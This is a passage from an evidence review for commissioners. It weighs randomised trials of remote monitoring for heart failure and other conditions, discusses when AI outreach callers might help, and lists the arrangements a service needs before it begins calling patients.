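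Later reviews have been less favorable. *Effects of Different Telemonitoring Strategies on Chronic Heart Failure Care*, published in 2020, pooled 21 trials with 10,536 patients and found 15% fewer deaths. Across 25 trials, it found 10% fewer hospital stays (confidence interval 1% to 19% fewer). Both results showed signs of publication bias. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and little overall effect on readmissions.

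Some of the pooled benefit may still be real. The trials tested very different services, and a large German trial, TIM-HF2, found a benefit with a stronger medical team reviewing the readings. The trial that most resembles the service on offer is more useful to a commissioner than the average across all of them. Tele-HF is the closest match for an automated symptom call with weekday review.

### BEAT-HF: adding a nurse and better equipment

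Ong, Romano and colleagues designed the BEAT-HF trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (2016), to fix the weak points of Tele-HF. They randomised 1,437 people aged 50 and over at six academic medical centres in California. A nurse taught the monitored patients about heart failure before they went home. The patients then received a scale and a blood-pressure monitor that automatically sent readings every day, along with answers to three questions about symptoms.

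Nurses at a central call centre also planned nine calls to each patient over six months, weekly in the first month and monthly after that. If a reading crossed a preset threshold, a nurse phoned to find out why. If the answer was worrying, the nurse either urged the patient to contact a doctor and notified the doctor too, or sent the patient to an emergency department. The nurses worked separately from the practices that treated the patients.

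| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 61 | 73 |
| How daily information arrived | Patient phoned in and used the keypad | Devices sent readings automatically |
| Planned nurse calls | None | 9 |
| Usual care | No contact unless the patient asked | Teaching before discharge, often one follow-up call |
| Median flags per monitored patient | 21 | 22 |
| Readmitted within 180 days, monitored v usual care | 49.3% v 47.4% | 50.8% v 49.2% |
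| Died within 180 days, monitored v usual care | 11.1% v 11.4% | 14.0% v 15.8% |

The extra nurses and equipment made no detectable difference to readmissions. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from about 3.6 percentage points fewer readmissions with monitoring to about 6.8 points more. The devices sent 221,211 readings, of which 18,531 crossed a threshold.

Patients used the equipment only about half the time. Ong and colleagues report a figure of 55% for the first month, described in one place as the share of days with a reading and in another as the share of patients who sent readings on more than half of their days. They regard low use as a critical factor. They also note that the hospitals, facing federal penalties for high readmission rates, had already improved their usual care, which left less for monitoring to add. That can't be the whole explanation,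 because Tele-HF had the same result even though its usual-care patients got no such help.

Two secondary results favoured monitoring. One was 30-day mortality, which was 3.4% in the monitored group and 5.4% in the other group, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. But the researchers had randomised patients while they were still in hospital, and the gap came from deaths before discharge, which monitoring at home can't have prevented.

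Monitored patients also reported better quality of life after 180 days, scoring 28.5 against 32.6 on a 105-point scale where lower is better. Regular contact with a nurse could explain the difference, but only 796 people answered the questionnaire, they differed from those who didn't, and they all knew which group they were in. A service that hopes to improve how patients feel can treat this as a reason to run its own test.

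### A positive study that reused the same patients

Medical Xpress' *Calling patients after heart failure may save lives* (2023), a press release from the Cedars-Sinai hospital, described 1,313 patients treated at six Californian centres between October 2011 and September 2013. It credited "old-fashioned talking on the phone" with better outcomes. It didn't mention BEAT-HF, although that trial had the same centres and dates.

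*Postdischarge Noninvasive Telemonitoring and Nurse Telephone Coaching Improve Outcomes in Heart Failure* (Kimchi, Aronow and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the press release, explicitly reanalyses the BEAT-HF patients with complete records. The death counts confirm the overlap. Ong and colleagues counted 100 deaths in the monitored group and 114 in usual care, and the reanalysis has 100 and 113.

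Across all 1,313 patients, monitoring affected neither readmissions nor the average number of days patients were alive during the six months, which was 164.0 with monitoring and 161.4 without. Kimchi and colleagues then divided the patients by how many other illnesses they had. Among the 156 people with nine or more, 14 in the monitored group died within 180 days, against 26 in usual care. Monitoring roughly halved the risk of death in this group, with a confidence interval from 73% lower to 2% lower. Among the 98 people with two or fewer other illnesses, seven died with monitoring and four with usual care.

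The result in the sickest patients is weaker than it looks. Four of the 12 extra deaths in usual care happened before the patients left hospital. The sickest patients received no more of the service than anyone else, averaging 4.9 phone calls against 5.4 in the middle group, and they were readmitted just as often whether or not nurses monitored them. The researchers chose the dividing line of nine illnesses from the spread of illness in this same sample, after the main trial had reported its null result. A post hoc analysis like this, devised after seeing the data, is more likely to produce a striking result by chance.

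The 2023 paper therefore suggests a new trial in people with heart failure and many other illnesses. Its 1,313 patients were already in BEAT-HF, so it adds no one to the evidence for phone calls. It would be misleading for a vendor to present it as a newer study that overturns BEAT-HF, and a reviewer who pools both papers counts the same people twice. *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, another post hoc paper from the trial, examines how regularly patients weighed themselves. Such comparisons can mislead because people often stop using the scales when they become ill.

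The press release also understated the effect. It said the sickest monitored patients were 25% less likely to die after 30 and 180 days. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death at any moment in the two groups, was 0.25 at 30 days and 0.51 at 180 days, so the reductions were 75% and 49%. The release attributed the benefit to talking, although these patients had also received a scale, a blood-pressure monitor and a teaching session.

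### The Whole System Demonstrator: a benefit with an odd control group

England's Department of Health commissioned the Whole System Demonstrator, which Nuffield Trust (2017) describes as the largest randomised trial of telehealth up to that time. It took place in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham, among people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Researchers randomised general practices, not individual patients. They wrote to 15,171 people, and 3,230, about one in five, took part, according to *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*.

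*Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reported the first results, which looked impressive. *Impact of At-Home Telemonitoring on Health Services Expenditure and Hospital Admissions*, an Australian study of a similar service, quotes the headline figures as a 20% fall in emergency admissions and a 45% fall in mortality. Hospital costs fell by only 8%.

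Admissions in the comparison group rose shortly after people joined the trial, although usual care should have carried on much as before. If something about joining the trial pushed admissions up among people who got no equipment, the telehealth group would look better even if the equipment did nothing. In a later summary of *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*, the evaluators acknowledge the concern that the trial itself had created part of the apparent benefit.

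Several things could have caused the rise. Recruiters visited people at home, which may have brought neglected problems to light. Each practice was also assigned to its group before its patients joined, so staff at the two kinds of practice may have enrolled somewhat different people. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A mortality reduction of 45% is also hard to reconcile with Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, although those trials enrolled only people with heart failure who had just been in hospital.

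A separate part of the programme is more relevant to services for older people who live alone. It tested telecare, meaning automatic sensors in the homes of people with social care needs, among 2,600 patients of 217 practices. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reports that 46.8% of those with sensors went into hospital over 12 months, against 49.2% of those without. The difference wasn't statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for one set of patient characteristics, and it wasn't significant when they adjusted for a score of predicted risk instead. Because the result depends on the method of adjustment, it is a weak basis for buying sensors to cut admissions.

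### COVID Watch: adding a measurement to automated texts

During the pandemic, Penn Medicine ran COVID Watch, which texted people with COVID-19 at home twice a day to ask how they were, and passed worrying replies to nurses. In a randomised trial published in 2022, some of the patients also got a fingertip oxygen meter and reported its readings, because low oxygen can be a sign of serious illness even in someone who doesn't feel breathless. These patients spent no more days alive and out of hospital over the next month than those who only answered the texts.

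This trial tested what a device adds when patients already get texts asking about their symptoms and nurses are ready to respond. Both groups got the texts, so it doesn't show whether texting helps. A buyer whose supplier offers a wearable or an oxygen meter as an upgrade to check-in calls should ask for a trial comparing the calls with and without the device.

*Remote Patient Monitoring at Home in Patients With COVID-19*, a review of the wider research, describes two small randomised trials in patients recovering at home after a hospital stay. In one, with 62 patients, monitored patients went home 1.6 days sooner, but the hospital remained responsible for their care for 4.1 days longer. The other had 150 patients. Among those who followed the plan, 7.9% of the comparison group returned to the emergency department because of COVID-19, and none of the monitored patients did. This difference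 disappeared when the researchers compared everyone as originally assigned, which preserves the benefit of randomisation. Vendors often report results for "engaged users", which can be misleading in the same way.

### Higher mortality in the Mayo Clinic trial

A trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota is the main reason to suspect that remote monitoring can harm patients. Commissioners tend to assume that at worst it wastes money, because it involves no drugs or surgery. *A randomized controlled trial of telemonitoring in older adults* (Takahashi, Hanson and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan to recruit people over 60 whose scores put them in the riskiest 10% for future hospital care, and to give half of them a home device that recorded measurements and symptoms daily and allowed video calls.

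The trial, published in 2012, had 205 participants with an average age of 80. Over a year, 63.7% of the monitored group went to hospital or an emergency department, against 57.3% of those in usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. But 15 people in the monitored group died (14.7%), compared with 4 in usual care (3.9%). The investigators couldn't explain the difference in deaths.

If monitoring had no effect on survival, a gap this large would appear in about one trial in 125 (P = 0.008). But researchers have run many similar trials, and if 32 of them had no true effect, the probability that at least one would show a difference this extreme in the harmful direction is about 12%. With three more deaths in usual care, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The 3.9% death rate in usual care is also low for patients who were 80 on average and whom the clinic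 had picked out as high-risk, so good luck in that group may account for part of the gap.

The larger trials are evidence that monitoring is not dangerous in general. In Tele-HF and BEAT-HF together, 192 of 1,541 monitored patients died, compared with 208 of 1,549 in usual care. Those patients were younger, though, and had one well-understood illness. *Suggestions for health information technology trials for respiratory disorders* discusses the Mayo trial under the heading "Possible erroneous algorithms", which suggests that faulty rules for handling the readings were to blame. That is a guess, and chance is also a plausible explanation. It would be sensible for a service that will phone frail people in their eighties to count deaths in both groups of any trial it runs, even when the trial's main aim is something else.

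### DOT-HF: an alarm that sent patients to hospital

*Intrathoracic impedance monitoring, audible patient alerts, and outcome* (2011) reports DOT-HF, a trial in 335 people with chronic heart failure who already had an implanted defibrillator. The device could measure the chest's electrical resistance, which drops as fluid builds up in the lungs. For half of the patients, doctors could see the measurements and the device sounded an alarm when they crossed a threshold. For the other half, the measurements were hidden and the alarm was off.

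Over an average of about 15 months, 29% of patients with the alarm died or were admitted to hospital for heart failure, against 20% of patients without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.063). Heart failure admissions alone were 79% more likely with the alarm (confidence interval 8% to 195%). Deaths were similar, with 19 in the alarm group and 15 in the other.

Chance could still explain the extra admissions. A difference that large would appear in about one trial in 45 if the alarm had no effect, and admissions were only one part of the main outcome. Stopping a trial early because its results look dramatic tends to exaggerate the effect, but this trial stopped early because recruitment was slow.

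Patients with the alarm made 250 outpatient visits and patients without it made 84, a difference too large to be due to chance. Patients who heard the alarm went to see a doctor, and doctors found signs of heart failure at a smaller share of these visits than at visits by patients without the alarm. This probably led to some of the extra admissions, because a device's warning may persuade a doctor to admit a patient they would otherwise have sent home. An outreach agent that tells people their answers are worrying could have the same effect, especially if it does so before a nurse has looked at the case.

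### More readmissions among older people after serious infections

The most recent warning comes from a trial of smartphone questionnaires. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,286 adults in western Pennsylvania who had gone home after a lung infection or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some got usual care, which included a nurse's call in the first week. The others answered a short or long questionnaire twice a week. They had the support of either nurses, who coordinated care with each patient's own doctors, or a stronger team with nurse practitioners who could diagnose and treat.

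None of the four combinations increased the number of days that patients spent alive and at home over the next 90 days. About 60% of the people offered monitoring enrolled, and they answered 56% of the questionnaires. Nurses responded to more than 94% of the alerts. Low engagement doesn't seem to explain the null result, because an analysis of only those who took part gave similar estimates. Kimchi and colleagues had reported that results in heart failure differed by how many chronic conditions patients had, but the researchers found no convincing difference of that kind here.

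Among patients aged 65 and over, 29.7% of those in usual care were readmitted to hospital, compared with 47.9% of those monitored by nurses and 38.6% of those monitored by the stronger team. Yende and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and their model gave a probability of about 98% that monitoring by the stronger team made things worse for these patients, and over 99% for monitoring by nurses.

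The harm to older patients could be due to chance. Age was one of ten characteristics the researchers had planned to examine, and patients under 65 showed the opposite pattern, returning to hospital less often with monitoring (about 36%) than without it (44.7%). In usual care, older patients returned far less often than younger ones, which is the reverse of what most hospitals would expect. If, by chance, unusually few older patients and unusually many younger ones returned to hospital in the comparison groups, that would produce both the harm and the benefit. In the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Remote Monitoring Alone Fails to Reduce Readmissions for Sepsis, Trial Finds*, Yende says the finding in older people is surprising and needs further study.

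The finding has a believable mechanism. Patients told interviewers that the response to an alert was mostly a referral to their own doctor or the emergency department, with some advice on managing symptoms. A programme that finds more problems but can do little except send people to hospital will tend to increase admissions.

More admissions aren't always harmful. PulmCCM's *Remote monitoring to reduce readmissions for sepsis ... increased readmissions*, a commentary for doctors, compares the trial with a similar one, ENCOMPASS, in which monitoring led to more readmissions but lower mortality. In the Pennsylvania trial, deaths among older people were slightly more common with monitoring, so there is no sign that the extra hospital stays saved lives. A service needs to count deaths as well as admissions to distinguish these two situations.

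### How often to call

CardioExchange asked Chaudhry whether weekly calls might have worked better than daily ones in Tele-HF. Chaudhry replied that it was hard to know, but that a daily call becomes a habit and is more likely to catch early changes. None of the trials described here randomised people to daily or weekly contact, so the choice must rest on indirect evidence.

That evidence doesn't favour daily contact as a default. Daily calls in Tele-HF, daily readings in BEAT-HF and twice-weekly questionnaires in Pennsylvania all left readmissions unchanged. Frequent contact also makes more work, because someone has to deal with every flag. Tele-HF produced about 1.4 flags per patient per week, compared with just under 0.5 in the AI heart-failure pilot, which called patients weekly. The comparison is rough because the two services used different questions and thresholds.

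Daily monitoring of a medical condition makes sense when the condition worsens over days, the questions or readings can warn of this, and a clinician is available every day, including weekends, to change the treatment. If no clinician is available daily, a daily call mostly flags problems sooner without anyone acting on them.

Daily welfare calls to people who live alone have a possible benefit that none of these trials measured. If someone falls and can't reach a phone, a daily call limits the wait for help to about a day, provided that somebody follows up an unanswered call at once. A council could reasonably choose daily calls for this reason, but it should judge the service by how quickly help arrives and not by hospital admissions, since the trials give no reason to expect those to fall.

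## Arranging the response before the calls: what the successful programmes had

A few monitoring programmes have arranged their response to flags well enough to benefit patients in randomised trials. Most treated heart failure, so their results can be compared fairly directly with the null results of Tele-HF and BEAT-HF.

### TIM-HF2: doctors on duty day and night

The largest success was a German trial, *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018). It randomised 1,571 people who had been hospitalised with heart failure in the previous year. Half got usual care. The rest got usual care plus home equipment that sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, oxygen level and a self-rating of their health to a telemedical centre in Berlin once a day.

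Four doctors and five nurses worked full-time at the centre, covering 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. every day. Overnight, one doctor was on call in the building and another at home. Rule-based software used the readings and a regular blood test to prioritise patients for staff review. The doctors could change a patient's medicines, arrange a home visit or admit the patient to hospital. Nurses phoned every patient once a month, and staff contacted anyone whose readings failed to arrive within 24 hours.

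Over a year, monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days to death or to unplanned hospital stays for heart and circulation problems, compared with 24.2 days in usual care. The hazard ratio for death was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), with about one fewer death for every 28 people monitored for a year. Most of the gain came from fewer deaths. The groups did not clearly differ in days lost to hospital stays alone, although monitored patients spent fewer days in hospital for heart failure (3.8 a year, compared with 5.6). Even this programme is therefore modest evidence for a service that aims to reduce admissions.

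The main result only just reached statistical significance, with a days-lost ratio of 0.80 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.00. Patients and doctors knew who was being monitored, but the committee that judged the deaths and admissions did not. More monitored than unmonitored patients left the trial early. When the researchers counted deaths for everyone up to day 393, including those who had left, the confidence interval ran from 46% fewer deaths to 2% more.

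The researchers also excluded people with major depression, because an earlier trial had suggested that they didn't benefit. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, calls the study population highly selected. Depression is common among isolated older people, so a council can't assume the result applies to the people on its list.

The centre achieved this result with frequent treatment. Its records show that staff reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times and changed medication 3,546 times, or 4.6 times per patient. They sent patients to an emergency department or admitted them about 100 times. In the AI heart-failure pilot described earlier, nurses made about 0.6 medication changes per patient over a year.

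The programme was expensive. The trial's 765 monitored patients joined over nearly four years, so the centre probably looked after about 160 at a time, or one full-time member of staff for every 18 patients. Staff must have spent some of their time on research, and a larger service would spread the night cover across more patients. NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, expected the cost to be high and recommended testing elements of the programme in the UK before rolling out the whole programme.

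The researchers then stopped the service and followed both groups for another year. The formerly monitored patients lost 5.95% of their days, against 6.64% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The follow-up was too small to settle whether the benefit lasts, but it gives no reason to expect that a year of monitoring keeps protecting people after it ends.

TIM-HF2 followed an earlier trial, TIM-HF, which had a similar centre with doctors available around the clock and found no effect in 710 people with stable heart failure. According to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, the odds of death were almost identical in the two groups, and the odds of going into hospital for any reason were 17% higher with monitoring, though that could be chance. Koehler and colleagues found signs of benefit among patients who had recently been in hospital and weren't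 depressed, so they ran TIM-HF2 in people of that kind. This is the right way to follow up a promising subgroup, and nobody has yet run such a trial in patients like the sickest in BEAT-HF.

### HERMeS: the patient's own team, in working hours

A Spanish trial got a larger effect without night cover. *Evaluation of mobile health technology combining telemonitoring and teleintervention versus usual care* (Yun, Comín-Colet and colleagues, 2025) randomised 506 people at ten centres who had just been in hospital with heart failure. For 24 weeks, half used a phone app to send daily readings and answer questions about symptoms, and had planned video appointments. The flags went to the heart-failure specialists and nurses already treating them, who worked a standard day. Staff could raise a patient's diuretic dose straight away under an agreed procedure.

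In the monitored group, 17% died of cardiovascular causes or had an episode of worsening heart failure, compared with 41% in usual care (hazard ratio 0.35, interval 0.24 to 0.50). Fewer monitored patients went into hospital for any reason (22% against 34%), and fewer died (15 against 27).

The HERMeS app raised 11,012 flags, about 1.8 per patient per week, more than Tele-HF's 1.4. Patients completed fewer than half of the symptom questionnaires. So neither a low volume of flags nor unusually diligent patients can explain why HERMeS succeeded. Its staff did act early, treating 270 episodes of worsening heart failure by increasing diuretic tablets, against 155 in usual care. They gave diuretics by injection outside hospital 21 times, against 62 in usual care.

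The size of the effect calls for some caution. The researchers had planned to detect a fall of 13 percentage points and found one of 24. The main outcome counted an episode only if it needed injected diuretics or hospital care, and the doctors who decided on that treatment knew which patients were monitored. A masked committee checked the events afterwards but couldn't undo those decisions. One centre probably supplied nearly two-fifths of the patients. The trial also excluded people without social support, and people with moderate or severe cognitive impairment unless they had a competent carer.

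Yun and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast between HERMeS and Tele-HF. The more convincing one is that the HERMeS service belonged to the team that treated the patient. The other is that Tele-HF enrolled more stable patients, but Tele-HF also took people within 30 days of leaving hospital, so recent illness can't account for the contrast.

### Implanted sensors

When the heart starts to fail, pressure in the artery to the lungs rises early, before the patient gains much weight. Doctors can implant a small sensor there, and the patient takes a reading at home each day. In the CHAMPION trial, 550 people in the United States and Canada had the sensor, but doctors used the readings to guide treatment for only half of them. Those patients had 39% fewer heart-failure admissions than the other half (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024, *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*).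 The sensor's manufacturer paid for the trial.

Two later trials also found a benefit, GUIDE-HF (1,000 patients) in an analysis of the period before COVID-19 and MONITOR-HF in 348 Dutch patients. When Clephas and colleagues pooled the three trials in 2023, they estimated about 30% fewer heart-failure admissions but found no clear effect on deaths. Trained staff in these programmes regularly review each patient's pressure trend and doctors adjust the drugs, so care doesn't depend on the patient noticing or reporting anything.

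Some people with heart failure already have a defibrillator that can send data. In the IN-TIME trial, these devices transmitted every day to 36 treating centres, and a central unit emailed a centre when something needed its attention. The centre's doctors then decided what to do, with no set protocol. After a year, 3.0% of the monitored patients had died, compared with 8.2% of the others, although heart-failure admissions did not differ clearly. The device's manufacturer funded this trial too. According to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*, the central unit forwarded only about four transmissions per patient per year. Tele-HF produced about 70 flags per patient per year.

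### Symptom questions in cancer care

A check-in call is more like the weekly symptom questions in the PRO-TECT trial than like an implant. Ethan Basch and colleagues randomised 52 American community cancer practices, with 1,191 patients whose cancer had spread. In half of the practices, patients answered the questions online or through an automated phone line. Severe or worsening symptoms triggered an alert to nurses at the patient's own practice, who could deal with the symptom themselves or take it to the oncologist. After three months, these patients reported better physical function, symptom control and quality of life than patients at the other practices.

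The final results, published in 2025, showed no difference in survival, although patients who answered the questions went longer before their first emergency visit. Basch's earlier trial at a single New York cancer centre had found a median survival of 31 months with symptom reporting and 26 without it. As with the automated texts in Pennsylvania, the most striking benefit did not recur in the larger trial. Patients did again feel better with symptom reporting, which is the most encouraging result here for an automated caller that asks about symptoms.

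### ASSIST-HF SIRIO: an AI assistant with a cardiologist behind it

In the ASSIST-HF SIRIO pilot, described earlier, the AI advised on drug doses and did not respond to flags. Navarese reports that a research administrator with no clinical training saw or phoned each patient every two weeks, asked scripted questions, and entered the answers, blood pressure, weight and latest blood results into a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The system looked up relevant passages in treatment guidelines and recommended starting, raising or holding each drug. If it detected a warning sign such as fainting or high potassium, it held back any increase and recommended escalation.

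A remote cardiologist reviewed every recommendation as it came in, could overrule it, and wrote any prescription. The trial reported no safety disagreements between the AI and the cardiologists. The AI group had fewer hospital stays, but each group had only 30 people.

The pilot also can't show whether the AI or the schedule improved patients' drug treatment. Patients in the AI group had an appointment every two weeks, while those in usual care had one when the clinic could fit them in. The researchers list regular visits as one reason the approach might work. Sessions every two weeks with an ordinary checklist and the same cardiologist might have worked as well. The pilot does show that a specialist can authorise treatment for patients whom somebody else interviews.

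### Explanation one: the signals were poor

The null trials may have failed because weight and symptoms warn too late or too vaguely. Tele-HF and BEAT-HF fit this explanation, as does the success of pressure sensors. Two other null trials, WISH and OSICAT, also fit, since they relied on daily weights and symptoms according to *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation*.

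TIM-HF2 and HERMeS do not, because both relied mainly on ordinary home measurements. In *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients*, Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024) used the TIM-HF2 data to measure how well the trial's rules had predicted a heart-failure admission in the following week. The rules had an area under the curve of 0.727, and a machine-learning model trained on the same trial had one of 0.855. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen day before an admission gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

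Positive predictive value was low for both the rules and the model, because fewer than one day in 100 was followed by an admission within a week. Averaged over all levels of sensitivity, it was about 2% for the rules and 6% for the model. These figures are somewhat unfair to TIM-HF2, because the analysis counts a true warning as false if staff responded to it and prevented the admission. Still, the trial succeeded with a fairly weak signal.

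The model's most useful input was an estimate of each patient's risk of dying within a year, calculated mainly from tests at the start of the trial, and the daily readings mattered less. An outreach agent that knows nothing about a patient's medical history would miss much of this information, even if it asked better questions.

Even if poor signals were the main problem, an AI caller with more natural conversation might do only a little better than Tele-HF's keypad. It would collect much the same symptoms, from people who may not notice them, and it can't measure pressure in an artery.

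### Explanation two: the response was slow or powerless

OptiLink-HF, a German trial of 1,002 people, shows how a response can fail. Implanted devices sent a flag when fluid seemed to be building up in a patient's lungs, and a doctor was supposed to phone the patient within two working days. Monitoring did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular admissions. Spethmann and colleagues report that 24% of the flags never reached a doctor. In 40% of cases, nobody contacted the patient, contact came too late, or the doctor didn't take the appropriate medical action.

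The table compares the heart-failure trials by who received the flags and what they could do.

| Trial | Who acted on a flag, and when | Power to change treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Treating practice, on weekdays | Yes, through its cardiologists | No fall in deaths or readmissions |
| BEAT-HF | Nurses at a separate call centre | No, they contacted the doctor | No fall in readmissions |
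| OptiLink-HF | Treating doctor, within two working days in theory | Yes | No benefit |
| TIM-HF (first trial) | Telemedical centre, day and night | Doctors on duty | No benefit |
| TIM-HF2 | Telemedical centre, day and night | Yes, the centre's own doctors | Fewer days lost and fewer deaths |
| HERMeS | Treating specialist team, in working hours | Yes, by agreed procedure | Fewer deaths and admissions |
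| IN-TIME | Treating centre, prompted by a central unit | Yes | Fewer deaths, similar admissions |
| CHAMPION | Clinicians reviewing pressure trends | Yes | Fewer heart-failure admissions |

Every programme in the table that worked had someone who could change treatment, including the two that relied on ordinary home measurements. But having such a person wasn't enough on its own, since Tele-HF's flags went to cardiology practices that could prescribe and the first TIM-HF trial had doctors on duty all night, and neither worked.

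The most direct test is the Pennsylvania trial of people recovering from infection or sepsis, because it randomised patients to a nurse team or to a stronger team that could diagnose and treat. Neither team improved on usual care, although older patients returned to hospital less often with the stronger team than with the nurses. The power to treat is therefore probably necessary for this kind of benefit, but it is plainly not sufficient.

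Round-the-clock cover looks less important than TIM-HF2 alone would suggest. HERMeS succeeded without it, probably because heart failure tends to worsen slowly. In Hinrichs and colleagues' analysis, the average risk score began to climb about three weeks before an admission, so staff who see an overnight flag the next morning may still have time to act. Someone lying on the floor after a fall cannot wait that long.

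If this explanation is right, a cheap AI caller that sends alerts to an already busy clinic will at best repeat the null results, however well it talks.

### Explanation three: many admissions were not preventable

Monitoring for heart failure can't prevent admissions for unrelated problems such as a broken hip. In HERMeS, it sharply reduced cardiovascular admissions, but 13% of monitored patients and 14% of the others were admitted for non-cardiovascular reasons. Tele-HF and BEAT-HF counted readmissions for any cause, which makes a benefit harder to see. People with stable heart failure also have fewer problems for a doctor to prevent. Monitoring showed no benefit in such patients in the first TIM-HF trial, but it did in the second, which chose people because of a recent admission.

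Two facts suggest this is not the full explanation. Admissions for any cause fell in HERMeS, where cardiovascular problems made up a large enough share of them. And monitoring didn't help BEAT-HF's patients either, though they had just been in hospital with heart failure. High-risk patients have more admissions that could be prevented, but preventing them still depends on what the staff do.

Even high-risk groups contain many people who will be fine without help. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care in Patients* cites an analysis in which people in a multi-sensor algorithm's highest-risk category had only a 7% chance of worsening heart failure in the next month.

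An outreach agent that phones everyone over 75 would face the worst version of this problem. People in this group are admitted to hospital for many reasons, each rare in any given week, and the agent would have no treatment ready for most of them. As with the Dutch follow-up calls, any effect on admissions is likely to be too small for an affordable trial to detect.

Together, the trials suggest that a programme succeeds only if its patients have a treatable problem likely to flare up soon and the people who receive the flags can treat it. Better signals help once both conditions are met. No trial has varied all of these factors separately, so this conclusion rests on comparing trials that also differed in country, decade and usual care. PASSPORT-HF, a current German trial, should show what a better signal adds to a good response, because both of its groups get regular phone support from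 heart-failure nurses and only one has the pressure sensor.

### Does AI supply the missing element?

The case for AI starts from the manual review of daily data in TIM-HF2, which Hinrichs and colleagues describe as a major barrier to wider use. If software can show staff the few patients who need attention, the same doctors can look after many more people. TIM-HF3, the subject of *An artificial intelligence (AI)-based approach to post-hoc vital signs processing* (2026), is testing such a model on new patients. Good filtering can save a lot of work. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* describes a system for implanted devices that raised about one flag per patient per year and needed only 0.57 full-time staff per 1,000 patients.

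An outreach agent could also take over the routine contact that TIM-HF2's nurses provided, such as interviewing patients each month and chasing missing readings. It could ask follow-up questions that a keypad menu could not. ASSIST-HF SIRIO suggests that AI can help with treatment too, by preparing decisions for a cardiologist to approve.

The case against AI callers is that most of them improve the parts of monitoring that already worked. Neither Tele-HF nor the Pennsylvania trial lacked contact with patients. Staff in Tele-HF already had plenty of flags to handle, and nurses in the Pennsylvania trial answered nearly all of theirs. More frequent and more fluent calls will produce more flags, and if the responders can't treat anyone, those flags will end in advice to see a doctor. In ASSIST-HF SIRIO, all the authority came from the cardiologist.

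Which side of the disagreement is right depends on what the clinic lacks. If its doctors are willing to adjust treatment but it has no time to find the patients who need it, AI can find them, and the savings could pay for the doctors. But AI worsens a shortage of people to respond if nobody has agreed to act on the calls. Before buying anything, a commissioner can find out which case applies by asking the clinic what it would do with ten more flags tomorrow morning.

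### What must exist before the first call

Germany has written many of these arrangements into a rule. Its Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what public health insurance covers, approved telemonitoring for certain people with heart failure in its *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Richtlinie Methoden vertragsärztliche Versorgung* (2020). The rule is looser than the service in TIM-HF2, because it doesn't require night cover and the patient's own doctor normally decides on treatment. Spethmann and colleagues report that a registry study, TIM-HF4, would start in 2025 to examine how telemonitoring performs in ordinary practice. Whatever the results, the rule is a useful model for a contract because it sets out who must do what by when.

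An outreach service needs the following in place before it phones anyone:

1. A named responder for every person on the list, with a named deputy. In Germany, the patient's doctor is responsible for treatment, and the telemedical centre for collecting data, reviewing flags and notifying the doctor. The centre can stand in for an unreachable doctor, but only if the two have agreed this beforehand. A welfare service needs the same clarity about which social worker or duty team takes a case.

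2. Stated hours of cover, including weekends and public holidays. The German rule has the doctor and the centre decide for each patient whether someone will check the data on those days, and put the arrangement in writing. An outreach agent has an advantage over a sensor here, because it can choose when to ask. If nobody works at weekends, the agent should call early in the working day and avoid Friday afternoons. It should also tell people when nobody will be reading their answers and what to do in an emergency.

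3. Written authority to act. For a medical service, this means a list of what the responder may do without asking anyone else, such as raising a diuretic within set limits, ordering a blood test or booking a same-day appointment. For people who live alone, it means being able to send someone to the door, and knowing who may enter if nobody answers. If the only permitted action is to advise the person to see a doctor, the service should not claim to do more than remind people to seek care.

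4. A time limit for each step, and a rule for what happens when it passes. The German centre must review a flag by the next working day and tell the doctor that same day if it may need medical action. The doctor has 48 hours to confirm receipt and report what was done, and the centre must ask if no reply comes. A reading sent on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday for review and until Wednesday for the doctor's confirmation. This may be tolerable when trouble builds over weeks, but it is far too slow for an unanswered welfare call.

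5. Enough response capacity, meaning that the responders can handle the expected number of escalated cases within the time limit. At the HERMeS rate of 1.8 flags per person per week, a list of 500 people would produce 900 flags a week. If each took five minutes, that would be 75 hours of work, or about two full-time staff before any treatment began. At the 2.4 minutes of nurse time per patient per week reported in the AI heart-failure pilot, the same list would need 20 hours. A programme should start with as many people as its staff can answer at the higher rate, and add more once it has counted its own flags.

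6. A rehearsal. Before launch, the manager can have a colleague play a patient who reports a serious symptom late on a Friday, then time how long it takes for someone with authority to phone back.

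## Choosing whom to call and obtaining consent

A team that can respond to 500 people has to decide which 500 to call. Many programmes pick the people who have had the most trouble lately, such as repeated hospital stays or a fall. These people are at high risk, but picking them makes almost any service look effective, because many people chosen at their worst moment improve without help.

### Why the worst-off improve anyway

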